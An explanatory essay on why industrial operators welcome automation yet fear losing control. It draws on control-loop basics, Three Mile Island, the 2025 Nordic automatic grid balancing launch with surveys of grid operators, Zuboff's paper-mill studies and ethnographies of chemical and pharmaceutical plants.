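# The human-in-the-loop paradox: why operators accept automation and fear losing control

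## What operators accept and what they fear

Operators monitor and control industrial systems such as power stations, refineries, paper mills and electricity grids. A few operators in a control room watch screens and adjust equipment that may be many kilometres away, and machines already do much of the controlling for them. Operators who talk about further automation often find it useful, even indispensable, but also worry that it will leave them unable to step in when it fails. "Human-in-the-loop paradox" is a descriptive label for this pair of attitudes, not an established term in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *The Human-in-the-Loop Autonomy Paradox* (Talvinder, 2026), a blog post about AI products, uses nearly the same words for a different claim, that more autonomous systems need more human oversight.

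### The job and the control loop

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers* describes the work in the electricity industry. Operators in power stations read meters and gauges, start and stop generators, and regulate output as demand changes through the day. Dispatchers run the network between the stations and the customers. They write switching orders to route current around a line under repair, and they respond when a line or transformer failure threatens to spread. Both groups typically work rotating shifts of 8 or 12 hours. Becoming fully competent usually takes several years of on-site training, and even qualified workers must keep training to maintain their skills.

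Control loops make most of the minute-by-minute adjustments. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a manual from the US standards institute, describes how a loop works. A sensor measures a physical property. A controller uses that measurement and a set point, the target value, to compute a correction. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, carries out the correction. The sensor then measures the result, and the cycle repeats.

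If a tank of liquid has to stay at 80 °C and the thermometer reads 78, the controller uses the two-degree gap to work out how much further to open the steam valve. It opens the valve, then eases it back as the liquid warms and the reading approaches 80. In this kind of control, called closed-loop, the machine measures the process and acts on it without waiting for a person. NIST contrasts it with open-loop control, where established settings determine the output, and with manual mode, where people control everything.

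As more of a process is automated, the operator does less by hand and monitors more. In manual mode, the operator does the controller's work, reading the thermometer and turning the valve. When the loop is closed, the controller takes over that work, and the operator chooses the set point and checks that the loop holds it. One loop can also supply the set point for another. For example, a supervisory program might lower the tank's target from 80 to 76, and the operator then oversees the program that picks the targets.

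Engineers have good reason to automate some control loops, which complete a full cycle in milliseconds. NIST's guide notes that people may be unable to meet such timing requirements reliably. Yet it also describes human oversight as essential in most safety-critical operations. It recommends that systems degrade in stages when something goes wrong, from full automation to emergency operation with operators more involved, and then to manual operation with no automation. That last stage depends on someone on shift still being able to run the process by hand.

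### In the loop, on the loop

With a human in the loop, the system needs a person's decision before it acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. If the operator does nothing, a valve the system would adjust stays where it is in the first arrangement but moves in the second. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of research on factory work, describes the industrial form of a human in the loop, in which software puts the data in context and recommends an action, and the operator keeps the final authority to evaluate and execute it.

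*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that people use "human in the loop" to imply that an AI system is safe without explaining what the human does, a habit it compares to greenwashing. Its most useful distinction is between an information loop and a control loop. Keeping a colleague "in the loop" means sending them information, normally without expecting them to act. In a control loop, measurements flow one way and instructions flow back, and something changes by default.

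Their complaint is mainly about AI decision systems, which in their view have no such return path. They accept that older engineering diagrams, which extend a sensor-and-actuator circuit to include a person, show a real human in the loop, so the metaphor is literally true in places such as control rooms. In a simple example from NIST, a sensor detects high temperature in a server room, and control-centre staff switch on the spare air conditioning because no wire runs from the sensor to the cooling. But the shift from control to information can happen in a plant too. An operator who sees every reading, while the system acts without waiting for approval, is in the information loop but only on the control loop.

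The phrase "human in the loop" also covers very different amounts of work. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end point, and close interaction between person and machine. Adding a person also doesn't guarantee a better result. Wilson and colleagues cite an analysis by Vaccaro and co-authors of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The combinations lost performance where the AI was stronger than the people and gained where it was not. The analysis covered decision systems in general, so it gives reason for caution in a refinery but not much more.

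The degree of automation is how much of the sensing, analysis, decision-making and action the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a ten-level scale for it in 2000. According to Elish's summary in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the computer offers no help at the lowest level and makes all the decisions without human input at the highest.

Meaningful control means having the information, skill, time and authority to change what the system does. An operator needs all four at once. One who has a working override button but only ten seconds to understand an unfamiliar fault has authority but little of the other three. The term "meaningful control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and concede that it still has no universally accepted definition. They describe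 oversight similarly, as the capacity to make informed choices in adequate time to influence the system.

### Four fears

An operator who dislikes the direction of automation may fear losing their job, their skill, or their authority to decide, or still being blamed after that authority is gone. People often treat these fears as one, although easing one can leave the others unchanged.

Job loss is the easiest fear to quantify. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that US employment of power plant operators, distributors and dispatchers will fall by 4%, from 43,700 in 2025 to 42,000 in 2035, while employment across all occupations grows by 3%. Automation is only part of the cause, because plants are also becoming more efficient and some forms of generation are declining. The Bureau projects a 1% rise for distributors and dispatchers alone, but it names rerouting power during an outage as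 a dispatcher task that lends itself to automation. Dispatchers could therefore keep their jobs but lose one of the tasks that matter most in an emergency. Among US workers in general, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) found that fear of job replacement made up 23.0% of the concerns it identified about AI automation.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) restates the irony Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, that operators have to take over systems they no longer have the skills to manage. It also describes a "monitoring paradox" in which companies install automatic controllers because they outperform people, then ask people to check that the controllers are performing well. In a trade that people learn largely on site, veterans may get rusty, and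 operators who joined after the automation arrived may never have learned the skill.

Operators can strongly fear losing the authority to decide even when their jobs and skills are secure. *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026), which covers employees in general, treats loss of control over how and when one works as a separate threat from loss of expertise, loss of status and job insecurity. It adds that people can worry about control even when they consider the technology useful.

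Flegel, Wessel and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomy and Safety*, surveyed 155 control room operators recruited in Germany. Of these, 106 worked in emergency services, 29 in maritime traffic and only 20 in public utilities. They rated eight imagined tools, including a system that would carry out tasks it had picked up from operators' conversations. For each tool, they said whether it would improve safety, whether it would preserve their autonomy and whether they wanted it. For all eight, wanting the tool correlated more strongly with expecting it to preserve their autonomy (0.40 to 0.63) than with expecting it to improve safety (0.23 to 0.39), although the gap was small for two of the tools.

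These are correlations in a self-selected sample, and the tools were aids for office work and well-being, such as reminders to drink, rather than systems that control a process automatically. Flegel and colleagues also suggest that operators may value autonomy because they need freedom to act in exceptional circumstances. If so, operators see autonomy partly as a safety matter, and its contrast with safety is less sharp than it appears in the numbers.

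The best-known illustration of the fear about blame is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A blockage in the feedwater system triggered an automatic shutdown, as the designers had planned. A relief valve then opened and jammed, letting cooling water drain away. The operators believed there was too much water and shut off pumps that had started automatically. Elish stresses that the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident, so their inference was wrong.

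Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline blamed human error. The presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish calls the operators a "moral crumple zone" because they absorbed the blame and protected the technology, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver. Elish does not deny that the operators made things worse, but argues that the coverage singled them out and passed over the interface designers, the managers who had tolerated a troublesome filter, and the regulators.

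Three Mile Island only partly fits the fear of losing control, because the operators still had the authority to override the safety system and did so, but they lacked information. *Bring Buttons Back* (2026), an argument for physical controls, takes from Elish the broader point that automation often shifts responsibility to operators at the moment of failure without giving them the tools to intervene. A legal duty of oversight can make this worse if operators are not also given those tools.

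### Why the two attitudes can both be right

Operators can accept automation and fear losing control without contradicting themselves, because the two attitudes can be about different quantities. Suppose a plant automates its response to common disturbances. Far fewer disturbances then need a person, but the operator is more likely to mishandle each one that does.

| Invented figures | Before automation | After automation |
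|---|---|---|
| Disturbances needing a person, per year | 100 | 20 |
| Chance of mishandling each one | 5% | 20% |
| Mishandled disturbances, per year | 5 | 4 |

A manager who counts failures has reason to be pleased that they fell from 5 to 4, but an operator who has just heard an alarm has reason to be uneasy, being four times as likely to mishandle it as before. The overall gain is also small. If the chance of mishandling an alarm reached 25% instead of 20%, the plant would be back to 5 failures a year. Even with 4 failures, the total harm would be unchanged if the average failure did a quarter more damage than it used to.

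The chance of a mistake in the table could rise even if operators lost no skill. Suppose the original 100 disturbances consisted of 80 easy ones, of which operators mishandled 1, and 20 hard ones, of which they mishandled 4. If automation takes over the easy 80, the failure rate rises from 5% to 20%, although nobody has become worse at anything. But if all 100 were equally hard, operators who kept their old 5% rate would mishandle 1 disturbance a year instead of 4. Their performance has therefore deteriorated, perhaps through lack of practice or because they have lost situation awareness, the knowledge of what the process is doing, why, and what it will do next. The fear of deskilling is well founded only in this second case, but the number of failures is the same in both.

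Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, a page from an industry cluster, leans towards the first explanation. It predicts that operators will intervene less often, but in decisions that are more complex, urgent and consequential. This is plausible, but the page offers no measurements to support it.

Accepting automation and fearing the loss of control are less opposed than the ten-level scale of automation makes them look. The scale seems to imply that giving the machine more to do always leaves the person with less control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects that trade-off. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) explains that he puts automation and human control on separate axes and holds that designers should often pursue a high level of both. A design can fail by combining high automation with little human control,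 or tight human control with little automation. An operator can coherently ask for a lot of both by welcoming automatic temperature control but refusing to give up the override. It is harder to say whether a plant can deliver this. An override preserves the operator's authority, but it does not by itself maintain their skill or keep them informed.

### Routine tasks and high-impact decisions

*Keeping the human in the loop* (Pöhler, Flegel and colleagues, 2025), a review of 85 publications, describes this tension for control rooms in general. In favour of automation, it cites evidence that people and machines together perform better with more automation, provided the automation is reliable, and that needless human intervention can then make results worse. It also reports that operators are often comfortable delegating routine or well-defined tasks because they want to keep the complex, high-impact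 decisions. In public utilities, it finds that operators welcome automatic monitoring and diagnostics but do not want a system to make massive changes without human supervision.

The review synthesises existing studies and presents no new data on attitudes. Its comparisons between kinds of control room rely partly on the German survey, which had 20 respondents from utilities, none of whom were asked about automatic changes to a grid. Its account of what utility operators want is therefore a reasonable hypothesis supported by little data.

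The preference may not be unique to operators either. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults who had used AI before about 45 uses of AI agents, from booking travel to managing money. In their written answers, participants often favoured letting the AI carry out much of a task while a person stayed involved, monitored it or had the final say. The participants weren't answering as plant operators, and a bad travel booking does far less harm than a blackout. Still, the similarity suggests that some of what looks like professional caution in a control room could be an ordinary wish to have the final say.

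Unlike someone booking a flight, an operator who gets that wish is left with the cases most likely to go wrong and loses the frequent, low-stakes work on which people in control rooms have traditionally practised. Handing over the routine disturbances and keeping the serious ones divides the work in the same way as the 80 easy and 20 hard cases above.

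## Nordic power-grid control rooms

In March 2025, four Nordic companies put into service a system that changes the grid by itself. The German survey did not ask utility operators about such a system. Around that time, Signe Svensson, a human factors researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, was studying operators in such companies with Jonas Borell and Anna-Lisa Osvalder. Their studies are small but unusually direct, because some participants were judging the automation of their own work.

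### Keeping production and consumption equal

A transmission system operator, or grid company, runs the high-voltage grid, usually for a whole country. Sweden has Svenska kraftnät, Norway has Statnett, Finland has Fingrid and Denmark has Energinet. *Being in Control*, a Swedish licentiate thesis (Svensson, 2025), describes four jobs in their control rooms. Balancing engineers keep production and consumption equal. Switching engineers reroute power around lines that are under repair or have failed. Power system analysts work out how much power the grid can safely carry, and an engineer on duty oversees the whole operation.

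The grid itself stores almost no energy, so production has to match consumption from moment to moment. The frequency of the current stays at 50 hertz when the two are equal, falls when consumption is higher and rises when production is higher. The Nordic Operations Development Group's *Nordic Balancing Philosophy* (2025), the grid companies' own account of balancing, gives the normal range as 49.9 to 50.1 hertz. If the frequency strays too far, generators may disconnect themselves for protection, which in the worst case blacks out part of the region.

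Producers send the grid company their plans and can usually revise them until 45 minutes before delivery. After that, the grid company is responsible for correcting any mismatch. It uses reserves, which are offers from power stations or large consumers to produce or use more or less electricity at a stated price.

Wind and solar power make this harder because their output depends on the weather. A hydropower station can normally produce what its owner planned, but a wind farm's plan is a forecast, and the error may appear only shortly before or during delivery. One balancing engineer told Svensson that wind power had made the work more stressful and that the work now needed more monitoring. Another wrote that fewer reserves were available.

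The Nordic market has also moved from 60-minute to 15-minute trading periods, partly to follow these swings more closely. Operators now balance four periods an hour instead of one. A respondent who worked on balancing concluded that everything had to be automated, because people could not repeat the same manual steps every 15 minutes.

### From telephone orders to an algorithm

The main balancing reserve is the manual frequency restoration reserve, or mFRR. Operators used to choose which offers to accept and order most of them by telephone. On 4 March 2025 an automatic system took over the routine part of this work, although the reserve is still called "manual". Statnett's *Confirmation of mFRR EAM go live March 4th 2025* describes the change as a move from 60-minute manual balancing to 15-minute automated balancing. Under the plan in Svenska kraftnät's *BSP Go-live for mFRR EAM* (2024),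 the last telephone deal would be for the quarter-hour ending at 13:00, and the first electronic order would be sent at 12:52:30.

The new process repeats every 15 minutes. Software at each grid company forecasts the imbalance in each price area and turns it into a request for more or less power. A program shared by all four companies then selects the offers that meet the requests at the lowest cost, given what the lines between the areas can carry. Each company's system sends the orders to its suppliers, who have 12.5 minutes to deliver in full. Smaller and faster automatic reserves correct any remaining imbalance.

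Operators have thus moved from being in the loop to being on the loop for routine balancing. They can withdraw offers from the automatic selection and order reserves between runs of the program. According to the Nordic Operations Development Group, they also have to decide quickly what to do when a power station suddenly stops. They still use the telephone to agree exchanges between grid companies and, in a critical shortage, to order suppliers to help.

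*Shadow Operation of the new nordic mFRR energy activation market* (2024), a presentation by the companies' joint programme, Nordic Balancing Model, describes this as a move from an "operator-centred" to an "algorithm-centred" model. It reports a trial in which the new system ran alongside the real one, using existing offers but with no operator in the loop. The Nordic region had no mFRR activation 13% of the time under the operators, compared with 0.1% in the trial.

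Part of the difference came from the operators' habit of letting a surplus of power in one area cancel out a shortage in another, as far as the lines allowed. The program does this only when it is cheaper.

The presentation gives an example in which area A is short of 51 megawatts and area B has 50 too many. Operators would have used B's surplus to cover 50 megawatts of the shortage and ordered 1 more from A. The program orders all 51 in A, where extra production costs €30 per megawatt-hour, and 50 less in B, where producers pay €70 per megawatt-hour to cut their output because they save more than that by not generating. Both approaches balance the grid, but the program's costs €2,000 less per hour. Orders to raise output in one area and lower it in another coincided in 21% of quarter-hours under the operators and 77% in the trial.

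This makes supervision harder, because operators can no longer spot a fault by asking whether they would have done the same thing. Even when the system is working correctly, it will often raise production in one place and cut it in another in ways they would not have chosen. To judge its decisions, they need to know something about how the program weighs prices and line capacity.

### What the interviewees expected

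For her first study, Svensson interviewed 18 people in the Nordic countries, whom she found through existing contacts and their recommendations. Nine worked in or close to operations. The others were six human factors specialists, two researchers and an employee of a supplier. Nine of the 18 had been operators at some point. Each interview lasted about an hour and consisted of open questions about how control rooms would change and what that would mean for the people in them.

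*Navigating the Future Control Room* (Svensson, Osvalder and Borell, 2024) reported on the first 16 interviews. Eleven interviewees thought that more automation could turn the operator into an observer, and six doubted that people would keep their skills and knowledge. But only three of the 16 came from grid companies, while eleven came from nuclear power. Two of the three from grid companies welcomed automation as a way to cope with a less predictable grid. The third was strongly negative and could not imagine AI handling such a complex system.

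The mix of professions among the interviewees also matters. *Teamwork in the Future Control Room*, by Svensson, Osvalder and Borell, reports that researchers and human factors specialists expected more radical change for teams than people closer to daily operations did. These specialists know the literature on automation well, so their worry about passive operators may partly repeat what they have read. The figure of 11 in 16 is therefore weaker evidence of what operators themselves fear than it appears.

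One interviewee from a grid company expected operators to be less involved in everyday work and then to struggle when something went wrong, with no support and little confidence in their own role. The same person said that much of an operator's training currently happens on the job, because operators still make the decisions. If a computer makes them, the company will have to provide that practice separately. Another expected operators to make decisions earlier, by choosing the data for the calculations, rather than close to the moment of delivery.

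### What 15 operators answered

For the second study, Svensson sent a questionnaire of 20 questions to Nordic grid companies and received 15 complete responses from people in the four control-room jobs. It asked how their tasks had changed over five years, how they expected and wanted them to change, and what they thought of their tools and of more automation. Svensson reports percentages, which convert to these numbers of people:

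| Statement, shortened | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| More automated tools will become increasingly common | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| They will make my tasks more efficient | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| My tasks will change as they arrive | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| I am optimistic about their introduction | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| My current tools improve my job performance | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| I am satisfied with my current tools | 4 | 2 | 9 |

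Nobody disagreed that more automation would make their work more efficient, but three people were not optimistic about it and another three took no position. At least three respondents must therefore have expected greater efficiency without being optimistic. This is the closest the numbers come to showing acceptance and unease in the same person. At least three people must also have been both dissatisfied with their current tools and optimistic about more automated ones, since nine were dissatisfied and nine were optimistic.

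The findings on reliability, stress and skills come from written answers, so they show what respondents worried about but not how many shared each worry. An engineer on duty described the frustration when complicated systems give wrong answers or stop working just when operators rely on them. Some respondents expected automatic balancing to reduce their workload as forecasts improved. Others feared that starting it before the tools were ready would cause stress and a lot of manual work.

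One power system analyst wrote that manual operation belonged to a time when flows were predictable and hydropower was easy to regulate. In the same comment, the analyst asked whether operators would keep practising the manual fallback procedures or forget how to manage without automation.

*Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, September 2026) is a journal article on 15 Nordic grid operators. It reports that operators see automation as essential in a more volatile power system but have concerns about reliability, stress and skill requirements. The sample size, population and type of study match those of the thesis, so the article should count as a fuller publication of the same questionnaire, not as evidence from a second group of operators.

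### More active now, more passive later

The thesis's central observation is that the volatile grid has made the operator's work more active, while automation is expected to make it more passive. A hydropower interviewee said the work had shifted from monitoring to action because the number of support services and markets had exploded. The balancing engineers' accounts of extra monitoring and stress also suggest a heavier workload.

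This helps to explain why an operator with too much to do might welcome a system that takes over the repetitive work and also worry about losing the practice that work provides.

The evidence for increased activity is stronger than the evidence for passivity, because operators reported the increase from experience but mostly predicted the passivity. Some questionnaire answers suggested the opposite of passivity. One respondent expected more operators with new roles, and another expected more positions in the control centre. A third thought operators might have to prepare for disturbances while the grid was still running normally. One balancing respondent already spent much of the working day checking forecasts and expected this problem to grow with automation.

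The work may therefore move to earlier in the day instead of disappearing. Operators would stay busy but could still become less able to take over, because checking tomorrow's wind forecast exercises different skills from deciding what to do in the minutes after a large power station stops.

### Poor tools and lost practice

Many of the complaints in the questionnaire were about how companies introduce tools. Respondents said they had too many tools, some very old and others new but full of bugs that took too long to fix. An engineer on duty wrote that tools often went into use before they were fully developed or tested, and that training sometimes meant learning by doing. Another respondent said that users had little influence over the final product. Alarms were also a problem, because many events had the same priority and operators could not tell which ones needed a reaction.

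Svensson and her co-authors conclude in the 2026 article that past tool overload and outdated systems contribute to operators' hesitation about automation. The engineer who was frustrated by wrong answers wrote that operators would accept more automation if it were more reliable. A power system analyst who complained of old systems and poor introductions wanted operators to stop double-checking numbers and trust an automated process. Both objected to bad automation, and better testing and training might persuade them to accept more of it.

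Better tools would not remove every worry, though. The analyst's question about manual fallback procedures becomes more pressing as automation improves, because operators get little practice working without a system that rarely fails. The engineer who wanted reliability also noted that automation mainly taught people to fix bugs and understand algorithms, and doubted that operators wanted to learn these skills. More reliable software would reduce the bug fixing, but operators would still need to understand the algorithm. It would also do little for those who value a feel for the physical process, which studies of paper mills describe in more detail.

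The grid companies shared the operators' concern that the tools were not ready, and postponed the launch of automatic balancing planned for 3 December 2024. eSett's *Postponement of Nordic mFRR Energy Activation Market (mFRR EAM) Go-Live*, a notice from the company that settles imbalances in the Nordic market, says the grid companies needed more time to introduce the process safely and effectively. Svenska kraftnät's *Procurement of automatic Frequency Restoration Reserve (aFRR)* adds that the companies would buy more of a faster automatic reserve at the launch, because introducing so many new procedures and IT tools at once put system security at risk.

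### The first year of automatic balancing

The grid remained at least as stable after the launch. Statnett's *Report on balancing 2026* (2026) shows that the frequency was outside its normal range for 10,330 minutes in 2024 and 5,094 in 2025, about half as long. Statnett attributes the improvement to automatic balancing.

That is probably only part of the explanation, since the frequency was already steadier before the launch. Fingrid's *Frequency quality analysis 2025* shows that the standard deviation of the frequency fell from 39.3 millihertz in January 2024 to 35.7 in January 2025, and from 39.9 to 33.0 in February. The year-on-year drop was often larger after March, reaching 10.2 millihertz in April. Fingrid's *Procurement of automatic Frequency Restoration Reserve (aFRR) in Q1/2026* (2025) attributes the improvement to several changes, including automatic balancing, 15-minute trading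 and fast batteries.

The extra reserves are another possible cause, but probably not the main one. The grid companies raised them to 500 megawatts in each direction at the launch and had cut them to between 250 and 375 by the last quarter of 2025, depending on the direction and the hour. Even so, December was the steadiest month of the year. The companies reduced the safety margin as results came in, which is roughly what calibrated trust requires.

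The better frequency supports the view of operators who expected automation to help, but it does not settle the fear about takeover. A year of good routine performance shows little about how well people would balance the grid by hand if the shared program failed, and it may even mean that they had fewer chances to practise. Svensson lists how operators have received the automation, and how it has affected their work, among the questions for future research. At least one respondent answered the questionnaire before the new balancing model started, so the responses cannot be used to judge the model.

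### How much 15 answers can support

Svensson sent the questionnaire through a contact person at each grid company. Some contacts never replied, and the companies keep the number of control room operators confidential, so nobody can calculate a response rate. Participation was voluntary, so the results may exaggerate dissatisfaction if operators annoyed by their tools were more likely to answer, or optimism if those interested in automation were.

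Even a random sample of 15 would give only a rough estimate. If nine of the 15 operators were optimistic, the true share in a large population could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 84% (95% confidence interval). The unanimous answer is stronger evidence, but it would still be compatible with a true share as low as 78%. Selection bias adds to this uncertainty.

Svensson argues that the remarkable consistency of the answers strengthens their validity. Respondents agreed on the direction of change but split six to six over whether their current tools helped them do their jobs. Switching engineers reported no change in their tasks, while analysts described an entirely new way of calculating grid capacity. The written comments are also less varied than they look, since three respondents account for more than half of the quotations in the findings chapter.

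The questionnaire is therefore poor evidence of how common an attitude is among Nordic grid operators, but much better evidence that it exists and why people hold it. A single analyst who thinks manual operation is over and also worries about forgetting how to do it shows that a person can hold both views, but showing that most operators do would take a far larger sample.

Large surveys of the general population have the opposite strengths. In February 2025, the European Commission published a Eurobarometer survey of about 26,000 people across the European Union on AI and the future of work. More than 60% viewed robots and AI in the workplace positively, and more than 70% thought they improved productivity, but 84% said that AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. Evidently, many people well beyond control rooms also approve of the technology but want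 safeguards.

The Eurobarometer's 60% is not comparable with the nine optimists out of 15. Its respondents were members of the public, including people without a job, and it did not report results for grid operators separately. It left out Norway, which is not in the EU but has one of the four Nordic grid companies. Its questions were about robots and AI in general, while the Nordic balancing program is an optimisation algorithm with a narrow task. The safeguards also differ. Privacy and transparency rules may protect an office worker whose employer uses AI to assess performance, but a grid operator also needs enough practice to balance the system when the program stops.

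## Paper mills and process plants

Paper-makers could learn about their product by touching it at almost every stage, whereas grid operators have always relied on instruments because nobody can feel whether a current alternates at 50 hertz. When paper mills moved their controls to computer screens, operators could compare the two ways of working, and researchers recorded what the operators thought they had lost.

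### Judging paper by hand and ear

Until 2009, Frogmore Mill in Hertfordshire, England, ran a paper machine that dated from about 1895. The mill is now a working museum. For *Memories of a Dying Industry*, Krebs (2017) watched paper-makers there run a smaller machine from 1902 and interviewed three of them. The paper-makers constantly walked up and down the machine, reached between the hot drying cylinders to touch the sheet, and adjusted the machine when something felt wrong. They could tell by touch whether the paper held the right amount of moisture at each point. With a hand on the reel as paper wound onto it, they could feel a thin spot beginning to form.

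Paper-makers also listened to the suction boxes, which pull water out of the wet pulp and get louder when the pulp is wetter than usual. One possible cause is over-refined pulp, which holds more water, so a change in the sound could send a paper-maker to look for a fault earlier in the process.

These workers were the sensor and the controller in the control loop, and their hands were much of the actuator. The job also required good timing, because an adjustment took a while to show in the paper and the workers often didn't know exactly how long. They learned the delays by running the machine.

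Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist, studied what happened when computers came between workers and the process. Her book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) draws on fieldwork in three paper mills and in several offices and other businesses. Burton-Jones summarizes its main claims, with page-by-page quotations, in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*. Mill operators who had judged pulp by touching and smelling it now had to judge it from data on a screen. At first they felt that their work had become invisible. They repeatedly told Zuboff that they had lost control and felt vulnerable and frustrated, and they distrusted the readings.

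The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a 1988 review of the book, quotes someone who compared the change to driving at night with the lights off while another person pressed the accelerator. Driving without lights represents a lack of information, and having someone else press the accelerator represents a lack of authority. A better display would address the lack of information but not the lack of authority.

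### Skill in the body and skill with data

Zuboff called the older kind of skill "action-centred". Workers learned it through their senses and used it while doing the job, but often could not put it into words. Working from a screen required what she called "intellective" skill, which combines abstraction, explicit inference and procedural reasoning.

If the moisture reading at the dry end of a paper machine starts to climb, a paper-maker standing there could touch the sheet. An operator in a control room sees an abstract number and has to know what it represents. The operator must then infer from other readings whether the paper is wetter or the sensor has failed, and work through a sequence of checks to find the cause. The screen may also show dozens of measurements that nobody could take by touch, so an operator who learns to read it can come to understand the process better than before.

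Zuboff found that some operators learned to work from the numbers. They first asked whether the numbers corresponded to anything real. Once they trusted the connection, many moved on to trends, relationships between parts of the process, and underlying causes. She argued that with enough practice, the new skill could become as instinctive as the old one. The mill workers' early distress therefore came partly from being beginners, which is a reason not to treat every complaint from the changeover as evidence of a permanent loss.

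But these operators already knew what wet pulp felt like and could attach the numbers to that memory, which someone hired after the changeover could not do. In an earlier paper based mostly on offices, *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (1981), Zuboff quotes a bank manager who had noticed that new staff never understood the processes behind the program because they had never seen the manual procedures. A bank is weak evidence about a paper mill, but the mechanism would be the same. A mill could easily miss the problem if it computerised successfully with its experienced staff, and discover it only after they retired.

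### Replacing judgment or informing it

Zuboff also distinguishes between two ways a company can use computers. It can automate, using the machine to do work that people did. It can also "informate", a word she coined for turning the work into information that people can learn from. Her website describes this as a duality in the technology itself, since a system that carries out a task also generates data about it.

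A controller that holds paper moisture steady, for example, might record every correction it makes. If the mill let operators study this record, they might notice that the corrections get larger whenever a certain supplier's pulp goes in. The automation is the same whether or not operators use the record, but studying it teaches them more about the process, which would help them if the controller failed.

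According to Zuboff, managers mostly chose to automate, often without considering that they had a choice. One reason was that a new system was easier to justify financially if it replaced labour. Another was that managers' authority rested partly on knowing more than the people under them, and operators who could read the same data might ask questions their managers couldn't answer. One interviewee told her that management was afraid to let workers learn too much about how the system operated.

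Zuboff describes a vicious circle that followed. Managers limited operators' discretion because they didn't trust them to be capable enough. Without discretion, the operators withdrew, and this seemed to confirm the managers' opinion. In one case, she traced disappointing performance to operators not exploring the data, experimenting or trying to improve anything. On her account, their employer had taught them that noticing things was not their job, though an outsider might have called them complacent or concluded that people are simply bad at monitoring.

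In her fieldwork, she also found two opposite problems with trust. According to The Christian Science Monitor, some workers had to depend on a machine they did not trust, while others relied on it so completely that they failed to recognise a real problem on the factory floor unless it appeared on their screens. The second problem is an unusually clear example of automation bias, since the evidence was physically in front of the workers.

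This evidence is rich but old. It comes from interviews and observation and does not measure how often operators missed faults before and after the change. The book's fame adds less support than it seems to. Burton-Jones examined 186 articles citing it in leading information-systems journals and classed 153 of the citations as cursory. Researchers had used its theory in a limited, piecemeal way.

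### A chemical plant before the tool arrived

*Process industry disrupted* (Vegter, Blok and Wesselink, 2025) is an ethnography of two plants where engineers were introducing data-analysis tools. The tools supported people's decisions but did not control the process, so a human was still in the loop. The study therefore helps test whether operators start to worry only when a machine takes over.

The researchers began building relationships with six companies in late 2019. Managers at four of them declined to take part, judging the plans too "academic" or too "explorative" to be of much direct benefit. Most of the companies had no AI yet, and those with new tools were not ready to let outsiders examine them. The two that agreed may be more willing than most to discuss how their staff experience technology. If so, the study could understate the problems elsewhere, but two plants are too few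 to tell.

One researcher joined the university group that was developing a tool for the chemical plant and attended its project meetings. The pandemic then closed both sites to visitors, so operators gave tours by carrying a tablet around while the researchers asked questions by video. The timeline lists six staff interviews at each plant, as well as meetings with managers and developers. A separate table lists the job titles of nine people at each plant. Only four of the 18 titles contain the word "operator", including one at the chemical plant. Much of what the study reports about operators therefore comes from people who manage them or design their tools.

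The chemical plant's tool was a statistical model built from past production data. It divided the plant into blocks, such as a mixer or a heater, and looked for relationships between them that might explain a poor result. In spring 2020 its developer presented it online to a plant manager, a production manager and a senior technologist, who were sceptical. One manager objected that earlier big-data exercises had produced physically impossible results. He added that any useful findings were usually small changes, such as a few degrees of temperature, that anyone familiar with the process could have suggested.

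The group decided that the technologist should keep the tool for now, to refine it and investigate bad batches. No operator took part in the decision. The developer had asked for operators to attend, but the plant's technical staff said that operators had little access to video calls.

The plant manager gave another reason for keeping the tool from operators until it was finished. If they decided from experience to raise a temperature and accept some lost efficiency, they would not want a notification about it every half hour. He described them as extremely conservative and thought they had to be, because their job requires caution and does not allow experiments. They trained on scenarios in which everyone knew their role, and any innovation meant changing those scenarios. He also thought it was healthy that they disliked technology whose workings they could not see.

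This is a reasonable argument for keeping an unfinished tool out of a control room, but it doesn't justify excluding operators from decisions about what the finished tool will do. They could have told the developer which alerts would annoy them.

A manager at the plant also described how the work was changing. Nobody was losing their job, but the plant needed fewer new recruits. With fewer people making rounds, each operator had more responsibility, and there was a fear of being left in charge of the whole factory with only three workers. Operators who once fixed leaking pipes now had to deal with crashed programs. So even workers with secure jobs can have good reason to fear having to take over from the automation, because fewer colleagues would be there to help.

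### A pharmaceutical plant after the tool arrived

The pharmaceutical plant grows living cells in bioreactors, large tanks in which operators must keep oxygen, acidity and other conditions within limits. It had recently introduced a tool that added a second interface to the usual monitoring system. When the researchers visited online in early 2021, one senior operator reported still logging in to the tool but said everyone else had stopped trying.

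This operator had seen the tool work. Once, while in another building, the operator received an email warning that the pH of a batch was dropping, although the regular system had shown nothing noticeable. The operator checked and soon fixed the problem. The operator also valued the tool's ability to compare batches. But nobody could watch another program for eight hours, and the overview screen that would have made it practical was not in use. The operator wanted alarms that warned of a falling value before it crossed a limit. The developers had built something similar, but it was unclear what each alarm was for.

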